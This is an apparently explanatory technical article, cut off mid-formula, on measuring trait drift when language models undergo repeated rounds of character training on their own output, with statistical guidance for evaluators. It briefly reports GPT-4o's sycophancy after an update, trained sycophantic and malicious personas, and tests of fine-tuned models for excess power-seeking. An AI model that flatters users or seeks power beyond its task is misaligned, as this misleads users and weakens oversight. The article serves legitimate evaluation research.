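# Measuring how strongly a language model's traits change over repeated rounds of self-generated character training

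## Character training on a model's own output, and what can change from round to round

Character training gives an AI assistant a chosen set of traits, values and manners, such as warmth, curiosity or dry humour. It is one stage of post-training, the series of shorter training stages that developers use to turn a large language model from a predictor of text into an assistant. It concerns how the assistant answers more than what it knows. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, made it an explicit stage with Claude 3 in 2024.

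Much of the training text comes from language models, often from the model being trained. Nathan Lambert, in *An Introduction to Character Training*, a 2026 lecture, quotes one of the few public accounts of how this works at Anthropic. Amanda Askell, who worked on Claude's character there, described writing the traits herself, then having the model generate questions that people might ask, answer them, and rank its own answers by how well they fitted the traits. If a developer repeats this procedure with the newly trained model as the writer, a playful model writes playful training data, and the next model may be more playful, less playful, or equally playful.

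Training can push a trait too far. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o using users' thumbs-up ratings, and the model began to flatter people so heavily that the company withdrew the update within days. Neither its offline evaluations nor its A/B tests, which compare versions on live users, had caught the problem. That case involved user ratings rather than self-written data, but the measurement problem is the same.

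Frontier laboratories keep most details of how they do character training private. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) presented the first open implementation and released their code, data and trained models. Their pipeline combines a constitution with two standard training methods.

### Constitutions, SFT and DPO

A constitution is a written list of statements describing the character that training aims to produce. The term comes from Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in December 2022, in which a model critiqued and revised its own outputs against plain-text principles. The method used these principles to compare texts. Lambert (2025), in *Opening the black box of character training*, contrasts their form ("Choose the response that is…") with the "I am…" statements that he and his co-authors wrote for the open pipeline. Anthropic's January 2026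 constitution is instead a long prose document about who Claude should be.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example texts. Each example pairs a prompt $x$ with a response $y$. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and training adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the token in the example becomes more probable. Over a whole response, training lowers

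$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}} = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Direct preference optimization (DPO) works on pairs. For each prompt there is a chosen response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$, and training makes the chosen one more likely relative to the rejected one. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, use a loss built on the ratio $r(y) = \pi_\theta(y|x) / \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)$. For one pair, before averaging over all the pairs, it is

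$$\ell_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log r(y^+) - \log r(y^-)]\big).$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from the start of training, and $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. At the first step the two models are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. Suppose training then makes the chosen response 2.7 times as likely as under the frozen copy and the rejected response 2.7 times less likely, so that the bracket is about 2. With $\beta = 0.1$ the loss has only fallen to about 0.60 and most of the initial push remains, whereas with $\beta = 0.4$ the loss is already near 0.37. A small $\beta$ therefore lets the model move further from its starting point.

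DPO strengthens whatever regularly distinguishes the chosen texts from the rejected ones, because nothing in this formula refers to a trait. That can include length, punctuation or a favourite opening phrase as well as the quality the developer had in mind.

### The open pipeline, step by step

Maiya and colleagues trained each of three small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B) towards 11 personas. These included humorous, poetic, remorseful, sycophantic and loving personas, and a deliberately malicious one.

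They wrote a constitution of about ten first-person statements for each persona. To get prompts that would let the character show, they wrote five by hand for each statement and had a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, extend these to 50, for roughly 500 prompts per constitution. They also added LIMA, an existing general-purpose set of prompts. Many of the prompts have no obvious connection to the trait. For example, the remorseful persona's list includes a request to explain entropy simply.

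The next stage is distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher. The teacher, GLM 4.5 Air, received the constitution in its system prompt and had to embody the traits without mentioning them. The student answered the same prompts without the constitution. The teacher's answers became the chosen responses and the student's became the rejected ones. Before training, the researchers removed the teacher's system prompt and reasoning, so each example held only a user's prompt and the two answers. They ran DPO with $\beta = 0.1$ on about six million tokens, adding a penalty for drifting from the original model's token probabilities and a small imitation term on the chosen answers.

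After distillation the student already shows the character, and here it starts to write its own lessons. Maiya and colleagues call this stage introspection. The distilled model, with the constitution now in its own system prompt, produced two kinds of text:

- 10,000 self-reflections, made by sampling 1,000 answers to each of ten requests, such as a letter to an earlier version of itself or an encyclopedia-style biography;
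- 2,000 conversations with itself, each ten turns long. At every turn the software swapped the roles of user and assistant, so the model always wrote as the assistant. In half of the conversations the instructions left the two copies free to pursue anything, and in the other half they invited the copies to reflect on themselves.

The researchers chose ten-turn conversations because shorter ones lacked invention and longer ones tended to become too esoteric to follow. They also found that the conversations were far more varied in their prose than the reflections, and they credit this variety with reducing model collapse, the loss of quality and diversity that can follow when models learn from model-written text. They then fine-tuned the distilled model on all 12,000 transcripts with SFT, in a single pass over about eight million tokens.

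This stage was meant to let the model fill in details of its character that the constitution leaves out, and it did. In its own biography, a Llama model with the nonchalant persona reinterpreted its name as "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI" and listed eight guiding principles, although its constitution has ten statements. Self-written data is a loose paraphrase of the constitution, and its additions and omissions carry over to the next model.

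### One round, and what it means to repeat it

A round is one cycle in which the current model writes training data and a model then trains on it. The introspection stage is therefore a single self-generated round. The distilled model is round 0, the fixed reference for later comparisons, and the finished model is round 1. Distillation does not count as a round, even though the student writes half of the text for it, because the student's answers are used only as examples to train away from.

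Maiya and colleagues stopped at round 1. In a second round, the round 1 model would write 12,000 new transcripts, training on those would produce the round 2 model, and so on. The results would then depend heavily on what is in the model's context when it writes the transcripts and which weights each round starts from.

In the open pipeline, the model wrote with the constitution in its prompt, and the researchers removed the constitution before training. The self-reflections then had no system prompt, and the conversations kept only a short notice that the user was another copy of the same system. The transcripts therefore show the character as it appears under explicit instruction, and SFT teaches the model to behave that way without the instruction. A developer who restored the constitution before every round would apply the same outside influence each time.

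Roe and colleagues studied the loop without that pull. They gave a model a trait by training it on a seed dataset, and this seeded model is their round 0. They then sampled its answers to open-ended requests for advice that did not describe the trait, and trained on those answers. SFT should change the model little in this setting. If a model trains on a very large number of samples from its own probabilities, the adjustments cancel on average because the data already matches what the model predicts. Small samples can still change the model, because a few dozen answers may happen to over-represent a habit. Sampling settings can too. Maiya and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7, and any temperature below 1 makes likely words even more likely. The adjustments also don't cancel when the model being trained is different from the one that generated the answers, which depends on the starting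 weights.

In continued training, each round starts from the weights the previous round produced. In restarted training, each round starts from the same initial model, so the trait can pass from one round to the next only through the data.

```
CONTINUED
  round 0 model writes data 1;  round 0 model + data 1  ->  round 1 model
  round 1 model writes data 2;  round 1 model + data 2  ->  round 2 model
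  round 2 model writes data 3;  round 2 model + data 3  ->  round 3 model

RESTARTED
  round 0 model writes data 1;  initial model + data 1  ->  round 1 model
  round 1 model writes data 2;  initial model + data 2  ->  round 2 model
  round 2 model writes data 3;  initial model + data 3  ->  round 3 model
```

With restarts, each generation has to learn the trait from examples alone, and whatever the examples don't convey is lost. With continued training, changes in the weights can accumulate. DPO widens this difference because its loss includes a frozen reference model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which Roe and colleagues set to the model each round started from. Under restarts the reference is always the initial model, so $\beta$ limits the total change, whereas under continued training the reference moves along with the model, so $\beta$ limits only the change in each round. In their main DPO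 design, the chosen responses came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the initial model, so every round pushed in the same direction, and whether traits grew depended largely on whether training restarted or continued.

The published introspection stage is a continued round, because its SFT starts from the distilled weights. To run it as a restarted round, we would have to choose the initial model. If that is the untouched student, the character can come only from the transcripts. Restarting from the distilled model keeps the teacher's contribution in the weights every round, so a trait that holds steady is weaker evidence that the self-written data can sustain it.

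### Trait intensity, amplification, maintenance and decay

Trait intensity is how strongly a trait shows in a model's outputs, on a stated measure and a fixed set of prompts. A score means little without both, because a poetic model, for example, will look more poetic on questions about autumn than on questions about tax returns. Over the rounds, trait intensity can rise (amplification), stay about level (maintenance) or fall (decay).

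Roe and colleagues turned the first of these into a rule. For each trait they put 12 fixed prompts to every model and had a judge model, a language model that scores other models' responses, rate each answer from 1 to 100 for the trait. Writing $s(M)$ for a model's score, they computed the change at round $j$ against the seeded model,

$$\Delta_j = s(M_j) - s(M_{\mathrm{seed}}),$$

and counted a run as amplification if $\max_{j \ge 4} \Delta_j \ge 15$. They chose 15 points to stay above the run-to-run noise of the judge. Take an invented run that starts at 40 and scores 44, 49, 53 and 57 over four rounds. The change at round 4 is 17, so the run counts. A run that jumps to 60 at round 2 and is back at 42 from round 4 onwards does not.

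The rule is sensible but has limitations. A single late spike satisfies it, even if the trait collapses in the next round. A model that starts at 90 can never satisfy it, because the scale ends at 100. Roe and colleagues also set no matching threshold for decay or maintenance. The obvious extension is to count a fall of 15 points or more as decay and anything between that and the rule's own threshold as maintenance, provided that the noise in the measure used is of similar size.

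Amplification can also be intended, since a developer may run a second round because the first left the assistant too bland. Whether a rise is welcome depends on the intended level, which constitutions seldom state. The mathematical persona's constitution comes closest to stating one, with a line that rules out bringing in mathematical insights "excessively or distractingly".

### Wording, target trait and side effects

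Surface wording, the strength of the target trait, and traits that nobody aimed at can all change in the same round, and one can change without the others. Maiya and colleagues give sample answers from Llama 3.1 8B before any character training, after distillation, and after introspection. Comparing the last two shows the effect of one self-generated round. Each answer is a single sample that the researchers picked as an illustration, so the answers show what kinds of change to look for but not how common those changes are.

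The sycophantic persona is the clearest case of a trait changing while some of the wording stays the same. When a user proposes an essay on why all music since the twentieth century is bad, both the distilled model and the round 1 model reply, "Your perspective on music history is truly remarkable." But the distilled answer also has "absolutely brilliant", "genuinely impressive" and "magnificent", while the round 1 answer moves on fairly quickly to jazz and production methods. Counting the shared sentence would show no change, but a reader would call the later answer less sycophantic. The remorseful persona, by contrast, apologised more after the round. When asked to name five dinner guests from history, the distilled model apologised twice and the round 1 model three times, before asking whether it might try again.

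A model can also keep using the same wording from round to round. When asked for the population of the United States, the poetic model began with flowing rivers both before and after the round, and both answers included a tapestry, a mosaic and autumn leaves. Constitutions describe qualities such as subtle imagery, but a model repeats particular images. If those images recur in enough of its transcripts, the next model learns them as part of poetry.

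Off-target traits are those that training did not aim at but changed anyway. The flourishing persona is built around the good of humanity, and its constitution favors directness and states that harsh truths are sometimes necessary. After introspection, Maiya and colleagues noticed that this model more often softened its direct answers with personal disclaimers such as "As someone who cares about your health", so the self-written data had worked against part of the constitution. The drop in scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, may be another off-target change. Qwen 2.5 7B fell from 54.7% to 47.9% with the flourishing persona and to 47.4% with the loving one. The researchers conclude that only the malicious persona brought notable losses of capability, and several other scores did hold or rise, but a drop of about seven points in truthfulness is worth investigating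 in a persona meant to be honest. Those figures cover the whole pipeline, so they cannot show whether the self-generated round caused the drop. Some off-target changes are welcome. When Maiya and colleagues ranked traits by what the models chose to express, traits opposed to the constitution fell although no constitution mentioned them.

No single measure captures all of these changes. A model can get a high trait score even when its output has degenerated. In one SFT run on a trait of superstitious optimism, Roe and colleagues' judge gave close to the maximum score to answers that consisted mostly of repeated lucky emojis. Adding a score for coherence, meaning whether a response is well formed and answers the prompt, helps but can still miss degradation. In their DPO example, the judge recorded only a limited drop in coherence while the average sentence shrank to a fragment by the fourth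 round. An average over one target trait also contains no information about other traits, and a stable average can hide the fact that a model expresses the same warmth in the same six phrases. Four kinds of measure each capture part of the change. Word and phrase counts, compared with similar human writing, find particular tics, but only those that someone thought to count. Style distance measures how far the writing as a whole has moved from round 0, but not whether the move is related to the trait. Trait scores, from questionnaires, judge models or pairwise choices, measure the trait directly and can cover off-target traits if the evaluator includes them, but they miss whatever the judge misses. Projections onto persona directions measure how far the model's internal activity lies along a direction that separates responses showing the trait from responses that do not, and they depend on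 that direction still meaning the same thing after several rounds of training.

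## Setting up a comparison that stays valid across rounds

With all four kinds of measure, an evaluator subtracts one round's value from another's. The difference describes the model only if everything else in the test stayed the same, including settings that seem harmless to change. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a model that can reason step by step before it answers, on medical advice, three quarters of which was subtly harmful. He then tested whether it would seek more power or resources than its task needed, and compared it with the same model fine-tuned only on correct advice. With reasoning on, the two models' rates of acceptable answers were within 1.2 percentage points of each other. With reasoning off, the same weights gave a gap of 30 points. An evaluator who switched reasoning off between rounds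 2 and 3 could therefore record a large change that round 3's training had not caused.

Most of the precautions have to be in place before round 1, because nobody can recover a deleted checkpoint or undo a model's training on the test prompts.

### What to save and what to hold fixed

At every round, the evaluator should save the weights, the training data, the prompts and system prompt that produced the data, and the random seeds. If a trait jumps at round 3, the explanation is most likely in the transcripts that the round 2 model wrote. The evaluator should also save every answer to a test prompt, because a better measure may turn up later. Kaplan kept the answers he collected, so he could later score them on a seven-point scale that he had not used at first.

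These should stay identical from round 0 to the last round:

- the test prompts and the system prompt, word for word;
- the sampling settings, including temperature and whether the model reasons before answering;
- the cap on response length, and the rule for answers that hit the cap;
- the judge model, its exact version and its instructions;
- the software and hardware that run the model.

Character training can change response length, and a longer answer has more room for the trait to show. Telling the model to be brief would alter the behavior being tested, so it is better to set a generous cap and record each answer's length beside its score. The rule for handling over-long answers can also affect the measured drift. Kaplan's fine-tuned models often used up their token allowance before answering, which the original model almost never did. At first he discarded those attempts and asked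 again. When he instead cut the long reasoning short and took the answer that followed, a drift of about 4 points appeared in the model that had earlier shown almost none.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against setting the temperature to zero to get repeatable scores, unless people will use the model that way. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most likely next token. Suppose a model is playful in 40% of its answers to some prompt. At temperature zero it gives one answer, which is either playful or not, so a rise from 10% to 40% may not show up at all, while a rise from 40% to 60% may look like a jump from never to always. In one of Miller's examples, switching to temperature zero triples the variance between questions.

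Hardware is the hardest item on the list to control. Kaplan found that the same unmodified model gave readings up to about 3 points apart on different server instances. The remedy is to rerun round 0 in every test session, on the same server as the new round, and compare results within that session.

### The target level and the two sets of prompts

Before seeing any scores, the evaluator should write down a target range for the trait's strength on the chosen measure, for example 55 to 70 out of 100 on prompts that invite playfulness and below 15 on prompts that don't. One way to find the range is to collect a few dozen answers of varying playfulness, have someone who knows how the assistant should sound pick the ones that are about right, and see how the judge scores them. The plan should also state the smallest change worth acting on, say 5 points, since the size of the test depends on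 it.

Inviting prompts give the model a natural chance to show the trait without asking for it. For superstitious optimism, Roe and colleagues used remarks such as "I found twenty dollars on the sidewalk today." The second set should test for spillover, which is a rise in the trait on prompts where it would be out of place, such as a question about a tax form, a bug report, or a message about a death in the family.

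The two sets need separate averages. In a preliminary run, Kaplan averaged over seven kinds of behaviour and found a change of 2.6 points, within the noise, even though one of the seven had fallen by about 18 points. The inviting prompts should also produce round 0 scores near the middle of the scale. Kaplan's seven-point judge gave 97% of one model's replies the top mark, which left almost no room to measure improvement and made small differences hard to detect.

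Neither set may enter the training data. If a model trains on a test prompt, its score on that prompt partly reflects memorisation. This leak is easy to miss in self-generated training because the model or a helper model writes many of the prompts, and a helper that has seen the test prompts as examples will produce close variants of them. The evaluator should write the test prompts separately and search each round's data for long shared runs of words and near-paraphrases before training starts. The evaluator should remove any match from the training data rather than from the test, which has to stay the same across rounds. Leaving a third set of prompts unused until the end also helps, because developers adjust their data after seeing scores, and over several rounds they tune the model to the first two sets without training on them.

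### What to compare each round with

No one reference answers every question about a round, and five are worth preparing:

- Round 0, the fixed reference, gives the total change since self-generated training began.
- The previous round gives the latest step, which helps to date a change. It is a poor guide to slow growth: 3 points a round adds up to 15 over five rounds, while each step may be too small to detect.
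- Human text, matched in genre and prompt, shows whether round 0 was already unusual. A model distilled from another model's answers may start with verbal tics that then hold perfectly steady.
- The initial model with the constitution in its system prompt shows how strongly the trait appears under instruction alone. Once a trained model goes well past that level, the written description no longer accounts for its behaviour.
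- A restarted branch, run beside the continued one, shows whether a change depends on carrying the weights forward. The two can share the first batch of data.

In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) ran ten generations of self-training, restarting from the same base model each time to keep drift in the weights out of their results. That design cannot show what continued training would have added, so the comparison needs both a branch that restarts from the base model each round and one that continues training the previous round's model. If the trait grows only in the continued branch, it is accumulating in the weights. If it grows in both, the data alone is enough to strengthen it.

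If the budget allows, a further control branch is useful, trained on the same number of transcripts as the character-trained model but written by the initial model without any constitution. Even one round of it gives an idea of how much change comes from fine-tuning itself, which changes a model even when the data is harmless. Kaplan's Llama model, for example, refused harmful requests 19 points less often after training on correct medical advice, so he measured the effect of harmful advice against that model instead of the untouched one.

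### How many prompts, and how many answers to each

A trait score is an average over a sample, so it would come out differently with other prompts or other answers to the same prompts. Miller separates the two sources. If $B$ is the standard deviation between prompts, $W$ the standard deviation between answers to one prompt, $n$ the number of prompts and $K$ the number of answers to each, then the standard error of the average is

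$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{B^2 + W^2/K}{n}}.$$

For a hypothetical trait with $B = 20$ points and $W = 15$, 12 prompts answered 10 times each give a standard error of $\sqrt{(400 + 22.5)/12}$, about 5.9 points. Using the same 120 answers on 120 different prompts gives $\sqrt{(400 + 225)/120}$, about 2.3. Repeated answers shrink only the second term, so 12 prompts would leave an error of about 5.8 points even with unlimited answers, because those 12 might happen to be unusually good at bringing out the trait. Roe and colleagues, whose test sets were that small, write that with more computing power they would have used more questions, more samples and a stronger judge.

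The formula assumes that the prompts are independent, which rewordings of the same question are not. Kaplan wrote 30 questions per behaviour with six paraphrases of each, and found that the similarity among paraphrases multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three. He therefore computed his intervals by resampling whole questions with all their paraphrases. Prompts that a model generated as variations on a handful of originals, a common way to build a large set quickly, are not independent either and need the same treatment.

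A trial run before round 1 supplies the two spreads. The round 0 model answers the whole set twice, and the evaluator treats the two batches as if they came from different rounds. Because the true difference is zero, any difference that appears is noise. In Kaplan's tests, it was typically about 3 points.

### Pairing the same prompts across rounds

A comparison between rounds can be much more precise than either score alone. Suppose a prompt about autumn scores 70 at round 0 and 74 at round 1, while a prompt about tax returns scores 12 and then 15. The prompts are 58 points apart, but they agree that the trait rose by 3 or 4. Subtracting prompt by prompt removes most of the spread between prompts. The standard error of the change is

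$$SE_\Delta = \sqrt{\frac{2B^2(1-\rho) + 2W^2/K}{n}},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two rounds' underlying prompt scores. An evaluator who ignores the pairing, or who uses different prompts in each round, has to set $\rho$ to zero. With the same invented spreads and a correlation of 0.8, the designs compare as follows. The smallest detectable change is 2.8 standard errors, the size that a test at the usual 5% level would catch 80% of the time.

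| Design | Standard error, unpaired | Smallest detectable change | Standard error, paired | Smallest detectable change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 prompts, 10 answers each | 8.4 | 23.5 | 4.1 | 11.6 |
| 120 prompts, 1 answer each | 3.2 | 9.0 | 2.3 | 6.3 |
| 120 prompts, 5 answers each | 2.7 | 7.6 | 1.4 | 4.0 |

Pairing also makes repeated answers more useful, because it removes most of the spread between prompts and leaves mainly the spread between answers. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found this pattern across many benchmarks. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models had to differ by 11 points to be distinguishable without pairing, but by only 2 to 4 points with pairing and averaging. New prompts still improve precision more per answer than repeats do, so repeats are best used when good prompts are scarce. In the invented example, 600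 prompts answered once would give a paired error of 1.0, compared with 1.4 for 120 prompts answered five times.

Wang also warns about reading trends off a curve. If a plot of trait score against round uses the same prompts throughout, the noise in the line comes only from randomness in the answers. Even a smooth line can depend heavily on the choice of prompts, so the interval around each change should come from resampling prompts.

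Precision matters most for a claim that a trait has held steady. Failing to detect a change is weak evidence of maintenance if the test could not have detected a large one. A better test is whether the whole 90% interval for the change fits inside a margin chosen in advance, such as 5 points either way. If the measured change is +1, the third design in the table, with pairing, gives an interval from about −1.4 to 3.4, which supports maintenance. The first design gives −5.8 to 7.8, which is too wide to show either maintenance or change. Kaplan uses this test with a margin of 5 points, but acknowledges that he did not fix the margin before measuring.

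### Repeating the training itself

The methods so far measure one set of checkpoints more precisely, but they cannot show whether the same procedure would produce similar checkpoints again. Each round involves chance twice, when the model samples its training data and when training processes that data in a random order, and the resulting differences carry over into the next round. For projections onto trait directions, Kaplan found that choosing other test prompts moved the readings by 1 to 3%, while training again with a new random seed moved some of them by about 20%, so an error bar based on prompts alone would have been far too narrow.

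Suppose three complete runs, identical except for their seeds, show changes of +2, +9 and +16 at round 4. The average is 9, but with a standard deviation of 7 between runs, the usual 95% interval is about −8 to 26. A developer who had made only the third run and tested it thoroughly would have reported +16 with an error of a point or two. With five runs and the same average and spread, the interval would be about 0.3 to 17.7, which only just excludes zero. These need to be five complete runs, because each round builds on the last and so five rounds of one run are not independent results.

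The evaluator also has to decide whether each repeat should reuse the same seeded model (round 0) or retrain it. Roe and colleagues tried both, with new random seeds for all later training. Reusing round 0 takes less compute, but the results then apply only to that particular round 0. The choice matters because they found that changing the seed usually removed the amplification they had seen in SFT.

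Guo and colleagues ran five seeds per condition and plotted each run beside the average. They note that with so few runs, one common method of computing 95% intervals captures the true value only about 81 to 83% of the time. Running five chains in each of two branches over five rounds requires 50 training runs, so most developers will have to accept fewer. They can still plot every run separately so readers can see when one chain is responsible for the average.

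### When the judge or the system prompt changes midway

A judge model that runs on a provider's servers can change while its name stays the same. Kaplan cites an audit in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. If the judge changes between rounds 2 and 3, the trait scores may jump even though the trained model has stayed the same. An open-weight judge avoids this, because the evaluator can keep a copy. Otherwise, the evaluator should request a dated version and have the judge rescore the same couple of hundred stored answers in every session. If those scores change, the judge has changed, so its old and new scores are no longer comparable and the new judge has to score the stored answers from every round, including round 0.

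Using the same frozen judge in every round works because a constant error cancels when one round's scores are subtracted from another's. If the judge rates every playful answer 8 points too high at both round 0 and round 5, the measured change between them is unaffected. Kaplan found that his judge gave the same label 98.5% of the time when it scored the same replies twice, and that it contributed little of the noise.

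Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, compared three judges on 141 items from a safety benchmark. Differences between the judges made up 43.8% of the variance in the final score, and their disagreements over particular items made up a further 16.7%. This does not contradict Kaplan, who asked one judge twice. A frozen judge is therefore enough for measuring change, provided that its errors stay the same as the writing changes, but not for deciding whether the assistant is inside its target range, because another judge might score the same answers 10 points higher. Adding prompts does not solve this problem. In Messing's simulations, intervals that ignored the choice of judge and prompt wording became less trustworthy as the number of items grew, because they narrowed around the result from one combination of judge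 and wording. Scoring at least round 0 and the last round with a second judge is an easy check.

The test should have its own short system prompt that stays the same in every round. If someone adds a line asking for concise answers partway through the project, later scores will combine the effect of training with the effect of that line. The prompt should leave out the constitution, because the test is meant to measure how much of the character has passed into the weights. If the deployed system prompt changes and its effect matters, the evaluator can rerun all the saved checkpoints under the new one.

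### Testing many measures at once

An audit of ten traits on two prompt sets over five rounds involves 100 comparisons. If nothing had changed, a 5% test would still flag about five of them, and reporting only those five would look alarming. Rules that take the highest score over several rounds have a milder version of this problem, because a longer run has more chances to cross the threshold by luck.

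Two standard corrections deal with this, and both start by sorting the p-values from smallest to largest. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if nothing had changed. Holm's method compares the smallest of $m$ values with $0.05/m$, the next with $0.05/(m-1)$, and so on. It stops at the first value above its threshold and flags the ones before it, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm to at most 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg method finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest value is at most $0.05\,k/m$, and flags the first $k$. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged results. This is a weaker guarantee, but it detects more real changes.

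Suppose five off-target traits have p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.033, 0.045 and 0.40. Without correction, four count as changed at the 0.05 level. Benjamini–Hochberg keeps two and Holm keeps one. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing model evaluations, can apply either correction across every pairwise comparison, not just the ones an author wants to report. People most often skip this full correction, which also has to include the measures they tried and dropped.

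It helps to name one main comparison in advance, such as the change in the target trait on inviting prompts between round 0 and the last round, and to treat the rest as exploratory. Benjamini–Hochberg suits the exploratory comparisons, but any change it flags needs a second test on the sealed prompts, because the largest change in a long list is large partly by luck. In Kaplan's preliminary run, for example, self-interest stood out with a fall of about 18 points, but when he wrote new questions for it and measured again, the fall was 12.

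## Counting words and phrases against human writing

Counting words takes the least work of any way to measure change between rounds, and it is the easiest to check, because anyone who searches the same saved answers gets the same number. Its main use is to find verbal tics. Wu, Li and colleagues (*Verbal tics in frontier language models*, 2026) describe a tic as a recurring expression with only a weak tie to what the text needs at that point, and they warn that frequency alone cannot identify one. For example, an answer about paint chemistry has to repeat "solvent". The evaluator therefore compares each count with how often people use the term in similar writing and how often the model used it at round 0.

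### Rates, shares and ratios

The rate per million words and the share of responses that contain a term are the two basic counts. If a term occurs $c$ times in $n$ words, and $d$ answers out of $N$ contain it at least once, then

$$\text{rate} = 10^6 \cdot \frac{c}{n}, \qquad \text{share} = \frac{d}{N}.$$

Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers of 300 words and uses "goblin" 30 times, a rate of 100 per million words. If 30 different answers each use it once, the share of answers containing the word is 3%, and the model may have a habit. If all 30 uses come from two answers about a fantasy game, the rate is still 100 per million but the share is 0.2%. However, the share grows with answer length. If the answers double in length and the rate stays the same, the share rises from 3% to nearly 6%.

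*AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (Juzek, 2026) removes the effect of length by checking only a 12-token window in each text. That suits its material, halves of news sentences. For an assistant's answers, the first 200 words would be a more sensible window, though this would miss tics in the closing lines of longer answers.

The frequency ratio divides the model's rate by the human one. Over several rounds it splits into two factors:

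$$\frac{f_5}{f_{\text{human}}} = \frac{f_0}{f_{\text{human}}} \times \frac{f_5}{f_0}.$$

Here $f_0$ and $f_5$ are the term's frequencies at rounds 0 and 5. If a distilled model uses "tapestry" 12 times as often as people do at both rounds, the first factor is 12 and the second is 1. The model overuses the word, but the self-generated rounds did not amplify the overuse. The human frequency cancels out of the second factor, so a badly chosen human baseline can distort the claim that the model overuses the word, but not the measured change between rounds.

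### The uncertainty of a change in rate

Suppose the round 0 model uses a word 20 times in a million words, and the round 1 model uses it 55 times in another million. The ratio is 2.75. For counts this small, the usual approximation works on the natural logarithm of the ratio, whose standard error depends only on the two counts:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{1}{20} + \frac{1}{55}} \approx 0.26.$$

The natural logarithm of 2.75 is about 1.01, so the 95% interval runs from $1.01 - 0.51$ to $1.01 + 0.51$. Exponentiating the endpoints gives a ratio between about 1.65 and 4.6. The word has almost certainly become more common, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

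A test set large enough for measuring trait scores can be far too small for comparing how often rare words appear. With 120 prompts answered five times at 300 words an answer, the test set comes to 180,000 words, far short of a million. The same two rates would then produce about 4 and 10 uses, and the interval for their ratio would run from roughly 0.8 to 8, which includes 1, or no change.

The training transcripts contain more text than the test answers. Maiya and colleagues' introspection stage used about eight million tokens, or perhaps six million words. At rates of 20 and 55 uses per million words, two rounds of that size would contain 120 and 330 uses, and the interval for the ratio would narrow to about 2.2 to 3.4. The transcripts cannot replace the test answers, because the model writes them with the constitution in its prompt. But an evaluator can search them for a tic and remove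 it before training on them.

These intervals assume that each use of a word is independent. But an answer that mentions a goblin once is likely to mention it again. If this clustering doubles the variance, the interval for 2.75 widens to about 1.3 to 5.7. The evaluator can account for clustering by resampling whole prompts with all their answers, as with trait scores.

### Watch lists and open searches

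A watch list is a fixed set of terms that the evaluator counts at every round. *SlopBench* (Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh, 2026) counted 17 constructions in emails, essays, social posts and workplace chat messages written by 18 models. For the well-known tics "delve", "tapestry" and "hope this email finds you", the median model was at or below the human rate in all four genres. Only em dashes showed a large gap in every genre. The lowest model rate was 12 times the highest human rate, although Roongta and colleagues caution that typography and the age of the human texts may explain part of the gap.

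Their scoring rule would not work for tracking change across rounds. Each item scores 0 at or below the human rate and 100 at three times that rate or above. Of the 64 combinations of item and genre, 33 scored 0, 15 scored 100, and only one scored in between. A phrase that went from three times the human rate to thirty times would score 100 both times. A repeated-training audit should leave the ratios uncapped.

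Roongta and colleagues also counted repeated openings, which needs neither a list nor human text. They sampled up to ten answers to each task and found the share that began with the most common five-word opening. They rescaled this share so that ten different openings score 0 and ten identical ones score 100. If seven of ten answers open the same way, the score is about 67. Models scored from 25 to 91. The method treats "Thanks for sending this over" and "Thank you for sending this" as different openings, so it underestimates how repetitive a model is. It also counts appropriate greetings as repetition. In most of the email tasks, the most common opening addressed the recipient by name.

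An open search counts every word and short phrase in the model's text and in a comparison text, and sorts them by how much their frequencies differ. It can find tics that no one has thought to look for. In *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) had several models each write 2,000 pieces from creative-writing prompts, and divided the frequency of every word, two-word phrase and three-word phrase by its frequency in human text. In Gemma 3 12B's output, the name "Elara" was 85,513 times as common as in the human reference, and "heart hammered ribs" was 1,192 times as common. The second phrase looks odd because they first removed common words such as "against" and "her". Removing these words would also hide constructions made mostly of common words, such as "it's not X, it's Y". They counted that construction separately and found that it was up to 6.3 times as common as in human writing.

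Paech and colleagues also found that models from the same family overuse similar terms, and that these terms differ between families. A student distilled from another developer's model may therefore pick up tics that are missing from lists made for its own family, so it makes sense to run an open search on the teacher's answers too.

The main problem with sorting words by ratio is that rare words come out on top. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) compared Llama 3.2 3B before and after Meta's post-training by having both versions continue scientific abstracts. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4 uses per million words, which looks like a real habit. But "theanine", a compound found in tea, also made the top 20, rising from 0.6 to 10.7. In a corpus of about two million words, that is an increase from one or two uses to about two dozen, and a few abstracts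 about tea could account for all of them.

The smoothed log-odds score corrects for this. It adds a small number to every count, so that a zero no longer produces an infinite ratio, and then divides the difference by its standard error. For a word with count $y_A$ among $n_A$ words of model text and $y_B$ among $n_B$ words of comparison text,

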